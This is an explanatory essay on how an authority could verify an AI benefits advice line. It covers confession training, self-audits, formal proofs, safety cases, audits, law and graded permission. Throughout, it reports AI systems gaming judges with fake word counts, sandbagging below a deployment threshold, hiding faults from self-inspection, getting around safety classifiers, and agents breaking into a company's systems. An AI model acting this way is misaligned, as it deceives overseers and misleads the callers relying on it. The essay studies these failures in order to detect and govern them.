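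If a developer asks a model to audit each of its answers and gives it a higher reward when the audit finds no fault, the model can earn that reward by no longer committing faults or by no longer reporting them. When the fault is sycophancy, ending it would mean changing how the model responds to opinions on every subject, while changing the report takes one sentence. Training strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward, so it may well produce a model that is just as sycophantic but always reports that it is not.

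The same thing can happen if the developer doesn't reward clean reports but lowers the reward for any answer whose faults the model admits. Amodei warns against training models on the results of "brain scans" for the same reason.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, whenever a system message asks for one after an answer. The confession lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer did follow each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting that it cheated.

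Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare confessions to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can collect a reward for turning themselves in and keep what they gained. They explain why honesty might earn a model more reward even if it can fool the judge. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick passes 50% of the time. Training on the task will favour the trick. If the model then denies using a trick, the denial might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But the model can easily show how the trick worked, and the judge can easily check. As long as the judge accepts such an admission more than 50% of the time, admitting the trick earns more reward than denying it.

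OpenAI tested this reasoning with a judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter from a famous chef in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at noticing the failures during training. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly 100% of its failures.

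Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction without confessing to it in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this rate as a share of all answers, not just those in which the model misbehaved. If a model misbehaved in 20% of its answers, a 4.4% rate would mean it failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour.

### Where separate rewards may fail

Separating the rewards removes the penalty for confessing, but it does not guarantee that confessing earns the most reward, which depends on what the judge can verify. On the advice line, a judge could read the caller's opinion and the model's agreement, but could not see what the model would have said without the opinion. It might accept a denial 90% of the time, because the answer looks reasonable, and an admission only 80% of the time, because nothing in the conversation proves it. Training would then favour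 denial. The developer could avoid this by rerunning some conversations without the opinion and giving the judge the results.

Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say it had broken a particular instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. This improvement could come from more thorough checking, greater honesty, or both.

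The results seemed worse on a test of sandbagging, in which the model learned that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the threshold, a motive an auditor would particularly want to know.

None of this shows how well confession training works on a model that would otherwise lie about its behaviour. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) studied models that make statements they believe to be false. The best remedies involved fine-tuning on general examples of not deceiving people and adding prompts that encourage honesty. Fine-tuning models to report their own deception raised the average honesty rate from 27% to only 52% in five situations that were not in the training data. Training a special part of the output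 to always be honest, much like a confession, did no better than making the whole assistant more honest.

*Spilling the Beans* (Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result on hidden objectives. Researchers questioned models that they had trained to report their own mistakes, and detected hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1. This score combines the share of hidden objectives found with the share of detections that were correct. The original model lied under the same questioning and scored 0. But the trained models revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of their objectives, so an auditor might learn that an objective exists without learning what it is.

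An operator's instructions can also undo the training. A small independent reproduction of OpenAI's experiment used an open model. The model's confessions stayed fairly honest when the instructions warned that failed answers would count against it, but when instructed always to claim full compliance, it confessed to only about 3% of its failures.

### When a model does not recognise its own fault

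According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed confessions in its tests were honest mistakes, made because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised it had done anything wrong. These are mainly failures of skill, and rewarding honesty will not correct them unless it also leads the model to check more carefully.

A better procedure can sometimes make a system's reports about its own work more accurate. In the small reproduction, models again had to write sentences of specified lengths. Most of the incorrect confessions disappeared when the researcher required the models to number every word before confessing. The models could count the words but often hadn't done so.

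The advice model could check its answers about savings in a similar way, by writing down the amount, quoting the relevant rule and comparing the two. Checking a calculation against a written rule is easier than deciding which rules apply to a caller's situation. But to recognise that it was wrong to tell a caller with chest pain to wait until Monday, the model needs much the same medical judgement that it needed to give the right advice.

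A confession also covers only the instructions the model lists. If the list omits "do not give extra weight to the caller's opinion", the model can truthfully report that it complied with every instruction listed. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer questions honestly without revealing problems nobody thought to ask about. They consider chains of thought better at revealing such problems because chains of thought are less rigidly structured.

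The same researchers tested whether another model could detect misbehaviour more easily from confessions or from chains of thought. Some tests concerned the influence of a hint or a bias. That model often did worse with confessions, though they sometimes improved its results. Barak and colleagues point out that confessions are meant to reveal wrongdoing, and being influenced by a hint is not always wrongdoing. This is a serious limitation for the authority, which wants to detect the influence of callers' opinions.

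### A fault that blinds its own checker

Suppose the advice model rechecks each answer before sending it, and the check catches 90% of faults in tests. Suppose also that half of all the faults that occur in use blind the checker. A caller says that savings in her husband's account don't count, for instance, and the model wrongly believes her both when it answers and when it checks the answer. Of 100 faults, the checker cannot see 50. It catches 90% of the other 50, or 45. Its real detection rate is therefore 45%:

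caught = (1 − s) × c = (1 − 0.5) × 0.9 = 0.45,

where s is the share of faults that blind the checker and c is its detection rate for the rest.

The developer might never notice the difference if it tests the checker by inserting wrong figures into good answers. None of those errors come from the model's own misunderstandings, so the measured rate will be 90%. To measure the real rate, the developer has to use mistakes the model made itself.

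Making the checker more independent would help more than making it more skilled. Reducing s from 0.5 to 0.2 increases the detection rate to 72%, while raising c from 0.9 to 0.99 increases it only to 49.5%. If s stays at 0.5, repeating the check can never raise the rate above 50%.

For some faults, the developer can reduce s without using another model. The developer can start a new conversation in which the model is given the caller's circumstances but not her opinion, then compare the two answers. This would catch many cases of sycophancy, because the second conversation leaves out the opinion that triggers it. It would not catch a wrong savings limit that the model learned in training, which would appear in both answers.

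Barak and colleagues see an advantage in having the same model write the answer and the confession, because the confession can draw on internal information from the answer that never appeared in the text. But the confession is then less independent, because a single fault in the shared weights can affect both. The researchers have not yet tested whether a model confesses more accurately to its own behaviour than to another model's.

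### Whether another developer's model restores independence

A model from another developer has different weights, so it may not make the same factual errors or have the same tendency to defer to the caller. But developers train their models on much of the same public text and then on similar human preferences, and some use other companies' models to produce training data. Sycophancy is common among their assistants, and switching checkers would not help if both deferred to the caller's mistaken opinion.

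Suppose the outside model also catches 45% of faults. If its misses are independent of the first model's, both will miss 0.55 × 0.55, or about 30%, and the pair will catch about 70%. But if neither model can detect the same half of faults, and each independently catches 90% of the rest, the pair will catch only 49.5%, hardly more than one model alone. Each model's detection rate is 45% in both cases, so to tell them apart the authority has to give both models the same faulty answers and count how many faults both miss.

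The outside model also has less access, since it can read the conversation but not the first model's activations. This matters little for questions about benefits rules, where the outside model can compare the answer with the rules, but it matters more if the authority wants to know why the first model gave that answer.

For some errors, conventional software of the kind Conjecture recommends is a better second checker than any language model, because the caller's confidence does not affect it. The authority would still have to prevent the language model from leaving out the husband's account when it extracts the savings figure.

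### Giving a model tools to inspect and change itself

Developers could give a model more access to its own internals by letting it use interpretability tools on itself. David Manheim uses the term "hyper-introspection" for an advanced form of this, in which a model could query its own weights and activations, trace a mistake to part of the network or to particular training data, and propose or even make changes to its weights.

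Manheim illustrates the idea with his dislike of mushrooms. He had been certain for at least a decade that he hated them, until he connected this with a story about eating one in the back yard when he was three and having his stomach pumped. He tried mushrooms again and now likes them. A hyper-introspective advice model might similarly trace its agreeableness to the ratings from its fine-tuning and propose a correction. Automated agents can already propose repairs to other models without needing to find the cause of a fault.

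Manheim accepts that these tools might help people monitor systems of roughly human ability, but he thinks developing them is dangerous. If developers reward a model when its self-inspection finds nothing wrong, they will favour versions that hide their faults from the inspection. People would also struggle to evaluate the changes a model proposed, because they have only rough rules for predicting the effects of fine-tuning and the model might understand itself better than they do. A model could also use these tools to pursue goals of its own.

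He calls his argument speculative and agrees that a model that can inspect itself may not be able to rewrite itself. He is concerned that the same companies are working on both abilities. He would prefer that nobody build systems smarter than people, and that researchers who want to make current systems safer work on human oversight.

Belinda Li is much more optimistic about models that explain themselves. Users could ask a model what led to its answer without needing a researcher with special tools. Li would also train a model's behaviour to match its explanations, as well as training its explanations to match its behaviour. A user could then tell the model to disregard her gender, and it would change how it reached its answers, not just how it described them. Such a model might also notice a hallucination or an unsafe plan and correct it before replying.

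Li notes that teaching a model to explain its behaviour may change that behaviour, so an explanation that was true when the developer collected it may be false by the end of training. Developers would have to keep producing new explanations and checking them.

Proponents of reflective AI suggest a more limited form of self-audit, in which one part of a system chooses actions and a separate part reflects on them. Their example is an adult who, when playing chess with a child, considers what the child will learn or enjoy as well as which move is strongest. In the simplest version, the reflective part uses models of the system and of other people to predict the result of a proposed action, and blocks the action if that result would be unacceptable. The researchers compare this to the inner voice that Socrates described, which stopped him from doing wrong but never told him what to do. More advanced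 versions would learn from experience, suggest alternatives and find new ways to represent what they know.

On the advice line, the reflective part could assess what would happen to a caller if her belief about her savings were wrong, then hold back the answer until the model had checked the rules. But if the developer built both parts from the same language model, a single fault could affect both. The proponents also accept that it is very hard for systems to model themselves in complicated environments, and that reflection does not relieve people of responsibility.

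Much of the disagreement is about whether a system can only read its internal states or can also change them. A system that can only block an answer may wrongly refuse to help someone, but it can't rewrite its own goals. Li's proposal goes further because it links a model's description of itself to its behaviour. This gives users more control over the model if they control the description, but a model that can revise the description itself may be able to change its behaviour without anyone's approval.

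With current systems, a developer can reduce the risk by letting the model read its activations but not alter its weights, keeping the findings out of the training reward, and testing every proposed change on a separate copy. These measures address much of Manheim's objection, but not his concern about systems so capable that people could no longer tell whether a proposed change was safe.

### What Löb's theorem rules out

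Some limits on self-audit apply however capable a system is. In 1955 the mathematician Martin Löb proved a theorem about formal systems, which derive statements from fixed axioms by fixed rules. The theorem applies to any such system, consistent or not, that can express ordinary arithmetic and reason about its own proofs. If the system can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true" for any statement P, it can also prove P.

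The proof uses a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then P is true". Suppose S is provable. The system can then prove both S and that S is provable, so it can prove P. The theorem assumes that the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", so P is true. Therefore, if S is provable, then P is true, which is what S means. The system can carry out this argument itself, so S is provable, and P follows.

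Suppose a system could prove that all its proofs are sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. It could then prove "if 1 = 0 is provable, then 1 = 0 is true". By Löb's theorem, it could therefore prove that 1 = 0. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that all its proofs are sound. An inconsistent system can, but it can also prove every other statement, including false ones, so its proof is not evidence that it is sound.

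The theorem allows a system to check a particular proof line by line. It also allows a stronger system to prove that a weaker one is sound, though that leaves open whether the stronger system is sound. The theorem does not directly describe a language model's self-checks, because a language model does not work by deriving statements from fixed axioms. It is still a good reason to distrust any plan that ends with a system certifying all its own reasoning.

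An advice line needs to make fewer mistakes, which doesn't require such a certificate. A fallible check can help if somebody has measured how often it works. If 10% of the model's answers are wrong and a self-check catches 45% of the mistakes, correcting those reduces the error rate to 5.5%. But people outside the system have to measure the 45%, using answers whose faults they identified without the model's help.

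## What verification before a high-stakes role would have to show

Verifying the authority's model starts with deciding what claim to test. "The model is safe" is too vague to test, while "the model knows the savings rules" is testable but leaves out most of what worries people about a system that advises them. The authority would most like to establish that its model does not manipulate callers.

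### Why "does not manipulate" is hard to specify

A test cannot count every change of mind as a fault, because an adviser's job is to influence people. For example, a model does well if it persuades a caller with chest pain to go to hospital instead of waiting until Monday, as he had planned.

Each obvious way to separate acceptable influence from manipulation fails in some cases. Defining manipulation as making false statements would exclude a model that discourages callers from claiming a benefit by telling them, truthfully, how long the form is and how many claims fail. Defining it as appealing to emotion would include a model that sounds alarmed about chest pain. A definition based on intent requires knowing what a model intends, which no present tool can reliably determine. Perhaps the ordinary meaning is closer to changing people's minds in a way they would object to if they understood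 it, but that would exclude flattery of the many callers who would not object to it.

Developers have the same difficulty. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI gives priority to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It handles persuasion separately, through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. If a model slowly made callers dependent on it, the harm would be gradual and hard to measure, however severe it was.

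Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports a test for harmful manipulation that simulates a covert influence campaign. A variant without the usual safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because models now score too close to the maximum and partly because the targets were simulated people. The authority would also need to know how the model treats ordinary callers when nobody has asked it to manipulate them.

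It could make more progress by dropping the word "manipulate" and writing down claims that its staff can test:

- Advice changes with the evidence. If the limit is £10,000 and a tester raises the caller's savings from £9,000 to £11,000, the answer changes.
- Advice does not change with the caller's wishes. The answer is the same whether she hopes to qualify, hopes not to, or doesn't say.
- Advice does not change with the authority's wishes. If the standing instructions mention a budget shortfall, callers still hear about the same benefits.
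- The model mentions every option that a competent human adviser would mention.
- The model does not discourage callers from checking its advice with somebody else.

The caller's wishes need a separate measurement because overall accuracy can hide their effect. Suppose 5% of callers state a mistaken opinion, and the model misadvises 40% of them but only 1% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is

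0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 3%.

The model is 97% accurate, yet a mistaken opinion makes wrong advice 40 times as likely. The authority should therefore also set a limit on the gap

P(correct | f, no opinion) − P(correct | f, mistaken opinion),

where f stands for the facts of the caller's situation. If the model is right about 97% of the time in both versions, measuring the gap to within one percentage point takes about 2,200 conversations of each kind.

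These claims are narrower than "does not manipulate". A model could satisfy them all while a lonely caller came to depend on ringing it every evening. They are also harder to apply to questions about health than to questions about benefits, because a caller's opinion about her own symptoms may be evidence as well as an expression of what she hopes is true.

### What a mathematical proof would cover

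Staff can test only a tiny fraction of the conversations a system could have. Formal verification can go further because a proof covers every case. It requires a specification of exactly what the system must do, a model of the world that states the assumptions about the system's surroundings, and a proof that the system meets the specification under those assumptions.

For the old benefits calculator, the specification might be that the calculator refuses a claim exactly when savings exceed £10,000. The model of the world would include the assumption that the figure entered is the claimant's true total. A programmer can prove that the calculator meets this specification for every possible figure. But if a claimant forgets an account that would take the total over £10,000, the calculator will wrongly accept the claim, even though the proof is valid.

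The same is possible for a very small neural network. Take a single unit that judges whether savings are over the limit. Its input x is the amount above the limit in thousands of pounds, and c is the caller's opinion, from −1 if she is certain she is under the limit to 1 if she is certain she is over it. The unit computes

y = max(0, 2x + 0.5c)

and classifies the savings as over the limit whenever y is above 0. If the caller is at least £1,000 over, 2x is at least 2 and 0.5c is at least −0.5, so y is at least 1.5. The unit is therefore right about every such caller, whatever she believes. But if she is £100 over and certain that she is under, 2x + 0.5c = 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so y is 0 and the unit agrees with her mistake. The attempt to prove that opinions never matter has exposed a fault.

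Larger networks are much harder to verify, because each unit of this type can be on or off, so n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations. Katz and colleagues addressed this in *Reluplex* (2017), using networks from an experimental system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had five inputs and 300 units, with up to 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Their method could rule out most of these without examining them. They proved, for instance, that when another aircraft was distant and much slower, a network's score for the advice "clear of conflict" always stayed within a fixed limit.

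A language model is far larger, and its inputs are also harder to specify. Distance and speed are numbers with known ranges, but a caller's opinion is spread through her words, and nobody can list every sentence that might express it.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out an ambitious version of formal verification in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want a mathematical model of how an AI system's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof other people can check. The proof might only establish an upper limit on the probability of harm. They hope AI systems will do much of the work of building the models and finding the proofs. Bloomfield and Rushby considered such proposals speculative in the June 2025 revision of their report.

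The main obstacle to verifying a system that influences people is getting the world model and the specification right, and better theorem-proving would not remove it. The model would have to predict how a sentence changes the beliefs of a caller who may be frightened, stubborn or half asleep. The specification would have to state which of those changes are acceptable, which means defining manipulation again, this time precisely enough for a proof. Any mistake in the definition would carry over into the guarantee. Bloomfield and Rushby note that even for conventional systems, stating the assumptions about the environment is often the hardest and most error-prone part.

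Defenders of formal methods can answer that a useful specification doesn't have to mention beliefs. It might require that the line never quotes a savings limit other than the published one, or never ends a call about chest pain without giving the emergency number. Programmers could prove that a small conventional program enforces these rules by checking each message before the caller hears it, without proving anything about the language model. Such guarantees are worth having, but a model can still mislead a caller with sentences that satisfy all of them.

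### How a safety case works

When engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power cannot completely prove that a system is safe, they write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case for an AI system that answers questions about savings would therefore not cover questions about chest pain. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable systems should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

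Bloomfield and Rushby describe a safety case as a hierarchy of claims. Each claim states a property of the system or its surroundings and needs support from smaller claims or from evidence, such as a measurement or an experiment. The case also includes an argument that this support is sufficient. Critics then look for doubts that could defeat each step, and a strong case has an answer to every doubt they raise.

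Since testing alone cannot justify confidence in a critical system, Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence about its design. Engineers must show that the specification meets the safety requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that anything extra in the program does no unacceptable harm. For example, programmers may install a whole mathematical library when the program needs only a few trigonometric functions. The advice line has this problem on a much larger scale, because the authority wants a model that explains savings rules but gets one that can also flatter people, write poems and discuss the caller's marriage.

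Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody can currently show that an AI model is free of faults, so they concentrate on limiting the damage. Fault tolerance means catching an error before it causes a failure. On the advice line, a conventional program could withhold any answer that contradicts the published rules. Failure management means failing safely, as a faulty train does when it stops. The advice line could transfer the caller to a human adviser. Resilience means recovering after harm, such as by finding and compensating callers who lost money.

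Engineers traditionally decide what to guard against by asking what would happen if each of a system's outputs were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that for AI, engineers may also need to ask about outputs that are dishonest, biased or offensive. The authority should add "agrees with the caller" to the list.

### A safety case for the advice line

The authority could begin with a modest top claim: when people ask about savings, at most one call in a thousand ends with seriously wrong advice, and callers' opinions do not change the advice. The claim would apply to one version of the model with one set of instructions, and health questions would go to human staff. Bloomfield and Rushby would call that error rate weak assurance, but it may be adequate if staff can correct mistakes.

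| Step in the argument | Evidence | Can present tools support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff know how the line could harm callers | Hazard analysis, complaints, recordings of calls to human advisers | Partly, because nobody can show that the list is complete |
| No more than one call in a thousand ends with seriously wrong advice | 3,000 random calls from a supervised pilot, with independent marking and no serious errors | Yes, if later calls are similar |
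| Callers' opinions do not change the advice | Thousands of paired conversations | Yes, for the kinds of question in the tests |
| A conventional program blocks answers that contradict the rules | Proofs and tests of that program | Yes for the comparison with the rules, partly for the figures the model extracts |
| The model behaves in use as it did in tests | Review of live calls, measurements of evaluation awareness | Partly |
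| The model has no other serious fault | Black-box and white-box audits | No |
| The version in use is the version that passed | A contract that fixes the version, new tests after every change | Yes, if the developer agrees |
| Staff notice failures and stop the line | Daily samples of calls, rehearsed shutdowns | Yes, for failures that reviewers can recognise |

Audits miss too many planted faults to support the claim that the model has no other serious fault. The authority can design the system so that its safety case depends less on that claim. If the model answers only questions about savings and a separate program checks every answer, many hidden faults will never affect a caller. Open-ended health advice can't be checked this way, so a safety case for that service would depend heavily on the claim that the model has no other serious fault, which present tools cannot support.

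The authority should then ask somebody to look for flaws in the case. That person might point out that if the model leaves out a husband's account because the caller is sure it doesn't count, the checking program will approve the wrong answer. The authority could fix this by having the program ask every caller a set question about a partner's accounts and read the total back before giving an answer. The authority would then have to test the changed system.

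Small doubts also add up. If the conclusion depends on six steps and the authority is 95% confident in each, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 6 × 5% = 30%. If the steps fail independently, that chance is 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%. A case is stronger if its conclusion still holds when some safeguards fail, as when staff who review live calls catch an error that the checking program missed.

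### What developers' own assessments rest on

Developers publish their assessments of a new model in a system card. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September, the company judges that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. For its reasoning, the company refers readers to a Risk Report from August.

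Opus 5.5 also went through an automated behavioural audit, which *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test. The audit puts a model into simulated situations, roughly 2,000 of them according to *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026). Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model to date. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents to its alignment tests, though it acknowledges that limits remain.

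The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from three weeks earlier, describes the evidence behind such a judgement more fully. Anthropic monitored the model's use within the company, reviewed its training for signs of cheating, measured its honesty, examined its internals and tested whether it could complete harmful side tasks undetected. It also had Claude review the assessment. The monitoring found the model getting around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it covered.

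Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. It also found that the model was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A safety case should include doubts like these.

The authority can learn a good deal from these assessments, but it needs to verify a different claim. An adviser can pose a low risk of catastrophe and still agree with one mistaken caller in three. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 on mental health and worse on influence operations in long conversations. Neither result shows how Opus 5.5 would apply the authority's rules to its callers.

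The forum essay *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticizes a change in Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold was a model that could help people obtain and deploy such weapons, and the new one is a model that could replace scarce experts. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but the essay argues that the new threshold is higher and that a model below it might still have crossed the old one. The authority could also set too high a bar for a "serious" error if it waited for the test results before defining the term.

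In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi doubts one of Anthropic's checks for sandbagging, in which another model graded 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests. Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its reasoning. Thezvi expects this assumption to fail just when the danger is greatest.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

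The guidelines came after several security incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should check their training data, avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in a task, and block further progress if a model's recognition of tests reaches a set level. Automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, because the model might learn to hide its intentions. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.

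IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers could each veto a training run, and that those in charge of the run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. This would give the people who write the safety case a reason to look for its weak points.

The September guidelines apply only to training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, describes a safety review that each model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The authority would still have to write its own case for the advice line, since OpenAI cannot know who will call it or what they will ask.

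### What outside auditors may see

Developers have an interest in favourable assessments of their own models. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, argues that the value of an audit depends on the auditor's independence, access and methods. Black-box access is the minimum, and white-box access helps with some problems, such as checking whether further fine-tuning would undo a model's safeguards. Auditors may also need "outside-the-box" access, which includes the training data and other information about how developers built the system. Where a service runs on another company's model, as the authority's does, auditors may need access to both.

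The access developers actually grant can be much narrower. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. It could send prompts to the model for ten business days and received no payment. METR studied how much the model might speed up AI research and did not assess the model's alignment. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

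METR disclosed all these conditions, so readers can judge the result. But an authority that read only Anthropic's announcement would learn that external evaluators had tested the model, and might assume that one of them had checked how it treats people.

Diakopoulos adds that audits are unsuitable for some harms to society because those harms appear only over a long period, and that somebody still has to act on an audit's findings. He considers data from real users better evidence than data from simulated ones. The authority could therefore ask callers for permission to share recordings with an independent auditor.

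A public body also has some power as a customer. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that US federal agencies prefer more interpretable systems for high-stakes uses and count a lack of understanding against a bid, though it concedes that ranking systems by interpretability is currently difficult. Until that changes, a public body would do better to demand specific terms, such as a fixed model version, notice of any change, and the developer's help with white-box tests.

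### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act already bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if those techniques impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies whether distorting people's decisions is the system's objective or only its effect. A caller who lost a benefit because a system sycophantically agreed with her would still have to show that the agreement was a manipulative or deceptive technique, which depends on how those terms are defined.

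The Act also classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess entitlement to essential benefits. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy, but they do not have to explain a model's weights. A phone line that only gives callers information may fall outside this category, even if its advice determines whether they apply.

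The EU has postponed these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits decisions and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles catastrophic risks under this law and systemic risks under the EU's. A few thousand callers losing their benefits would fall far below California's threshold.

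In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board committees, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

### Letting influence grow with the evidence

The authority could use graded permission, giving its model more influence only as the evidence about the model improves. This is because neither existing law nor current tools would let it verify the model for every role at once.

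Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar approach for aircraft, called bootstrapping. Engineers may need confidence in a fleet for about a billion flying hours over its lifetime, but for only about 100,000 in its first year, when few aircraft are in service. If they already have good reason to trust the design, 10,000 hours of testing can justify the first year of flying, and that year's experience can then justify the next. The authority has no such reason to trust its language model, but it could have some confidence in a narrow system paired with a program that checks its answers.

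Developers have already widened and narrowed a model's permissions in response to evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in ways earlier tests had not captured. OpenAI paused employees' access, built new tests from the failures, improved its monitoring, and then restored limited access.

For the authority, a scheme might look like this:

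| Role | Evidence before the model takes it | What would withdraw permission |
|---|---|---|
| Finding published rules for staff | Accuracy on a sample that staff can check | An error rate above the agreed limit |
| Answering callers' questions about savings | The safety case above, including a supervised pilot | A gap between callers with different opinions, or a change of model without new tests |
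| Advising a caseworker on a claim | Comparison with caseworkers who have not seen the model's output, results for each group of claimants, proof that caseworkers reject bad advice | Worse results for one group, or caseworkers who almost never disagree |
| Directing callers with symptoms to the right service | A clinical trial with follow-up, and immediate transfer of urgent cases to a person | Missed emergencies or a rise in delayed treatment |
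| Refusing claims without a caseworker | The evidence for advising a caseworker, a reason that claimants can challenge, and an appeal before payments stop | Wrong refusals in a random sample, or slow appeals |
| Open-ended health advice or companionship | Long-term studies of outcomes, and audit methods that have reliably found accidental faults | Growing dependence, or a serious fault that earlier checks missed |

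Permission should also limit the number of calls the system can handle. At one serious error per thousand calls, a pilot handling 1,000 calls a week would mislead about one person a week, while a national service handling 100,000 would mislead about 100. To keep the national figure at one, the system would need an error rate of one in 100,000, and the authority would need about 300,000 calls without a serious error to establish that rate.

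Withdrawing a system has to be quick and largely automatic, because people who run a popular service will be tempted to wait for more evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's rule for likely breaches of critical security boundaries. Staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI can also stop its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order.

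A break-in can set off an alarm, but a growing tendency to agree with callers may take weeks to show up in samples. The authority should therefore decide in advance how large a gap would require suspending the service, and keep enough human advisers to take over. Without them, a suspension would leave callers with no advice, and managers could cite that as a reason not to order it.

### Whether anyone could afford to wait

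All this takes time, and developers replace their models quickly. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only three weeks after Fable 5.1, far less than a clinical trial needs to follow its patients. The evidence might always be about a model that its developer has already replaced. A company that waits for evidence may also lose customers to one that doesn't, and the delay may leave callers waiting longer for a human adviser.

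OpenAI's experience supports part of this objection. IT之家 reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

The objection applies less to the authority, because it is not competing with anyone. It can keep a version that has passed its tests while newer ones appear, as long as the developer still offers it. It can also rerun thousands of paired conversations overnight and use conventional software to mark the answers about savings. Only the evidence that takes a long time to gather has to be collected again for a new model, which is a reason to change models less often in roles that need such evidence.

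Developers would need shared rules. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass a set level of capability. They argue that common standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind competitors. For the first level, they want the criteria to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. InfoCom notes that the proposal leaves open how the standards would be enforced, and that it relies partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures because the figures come from the company's internal code.

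Even an enforceable version would do little for the advice line if its checks began only at a future capability level, because assistants were already sycophantic in 2023.
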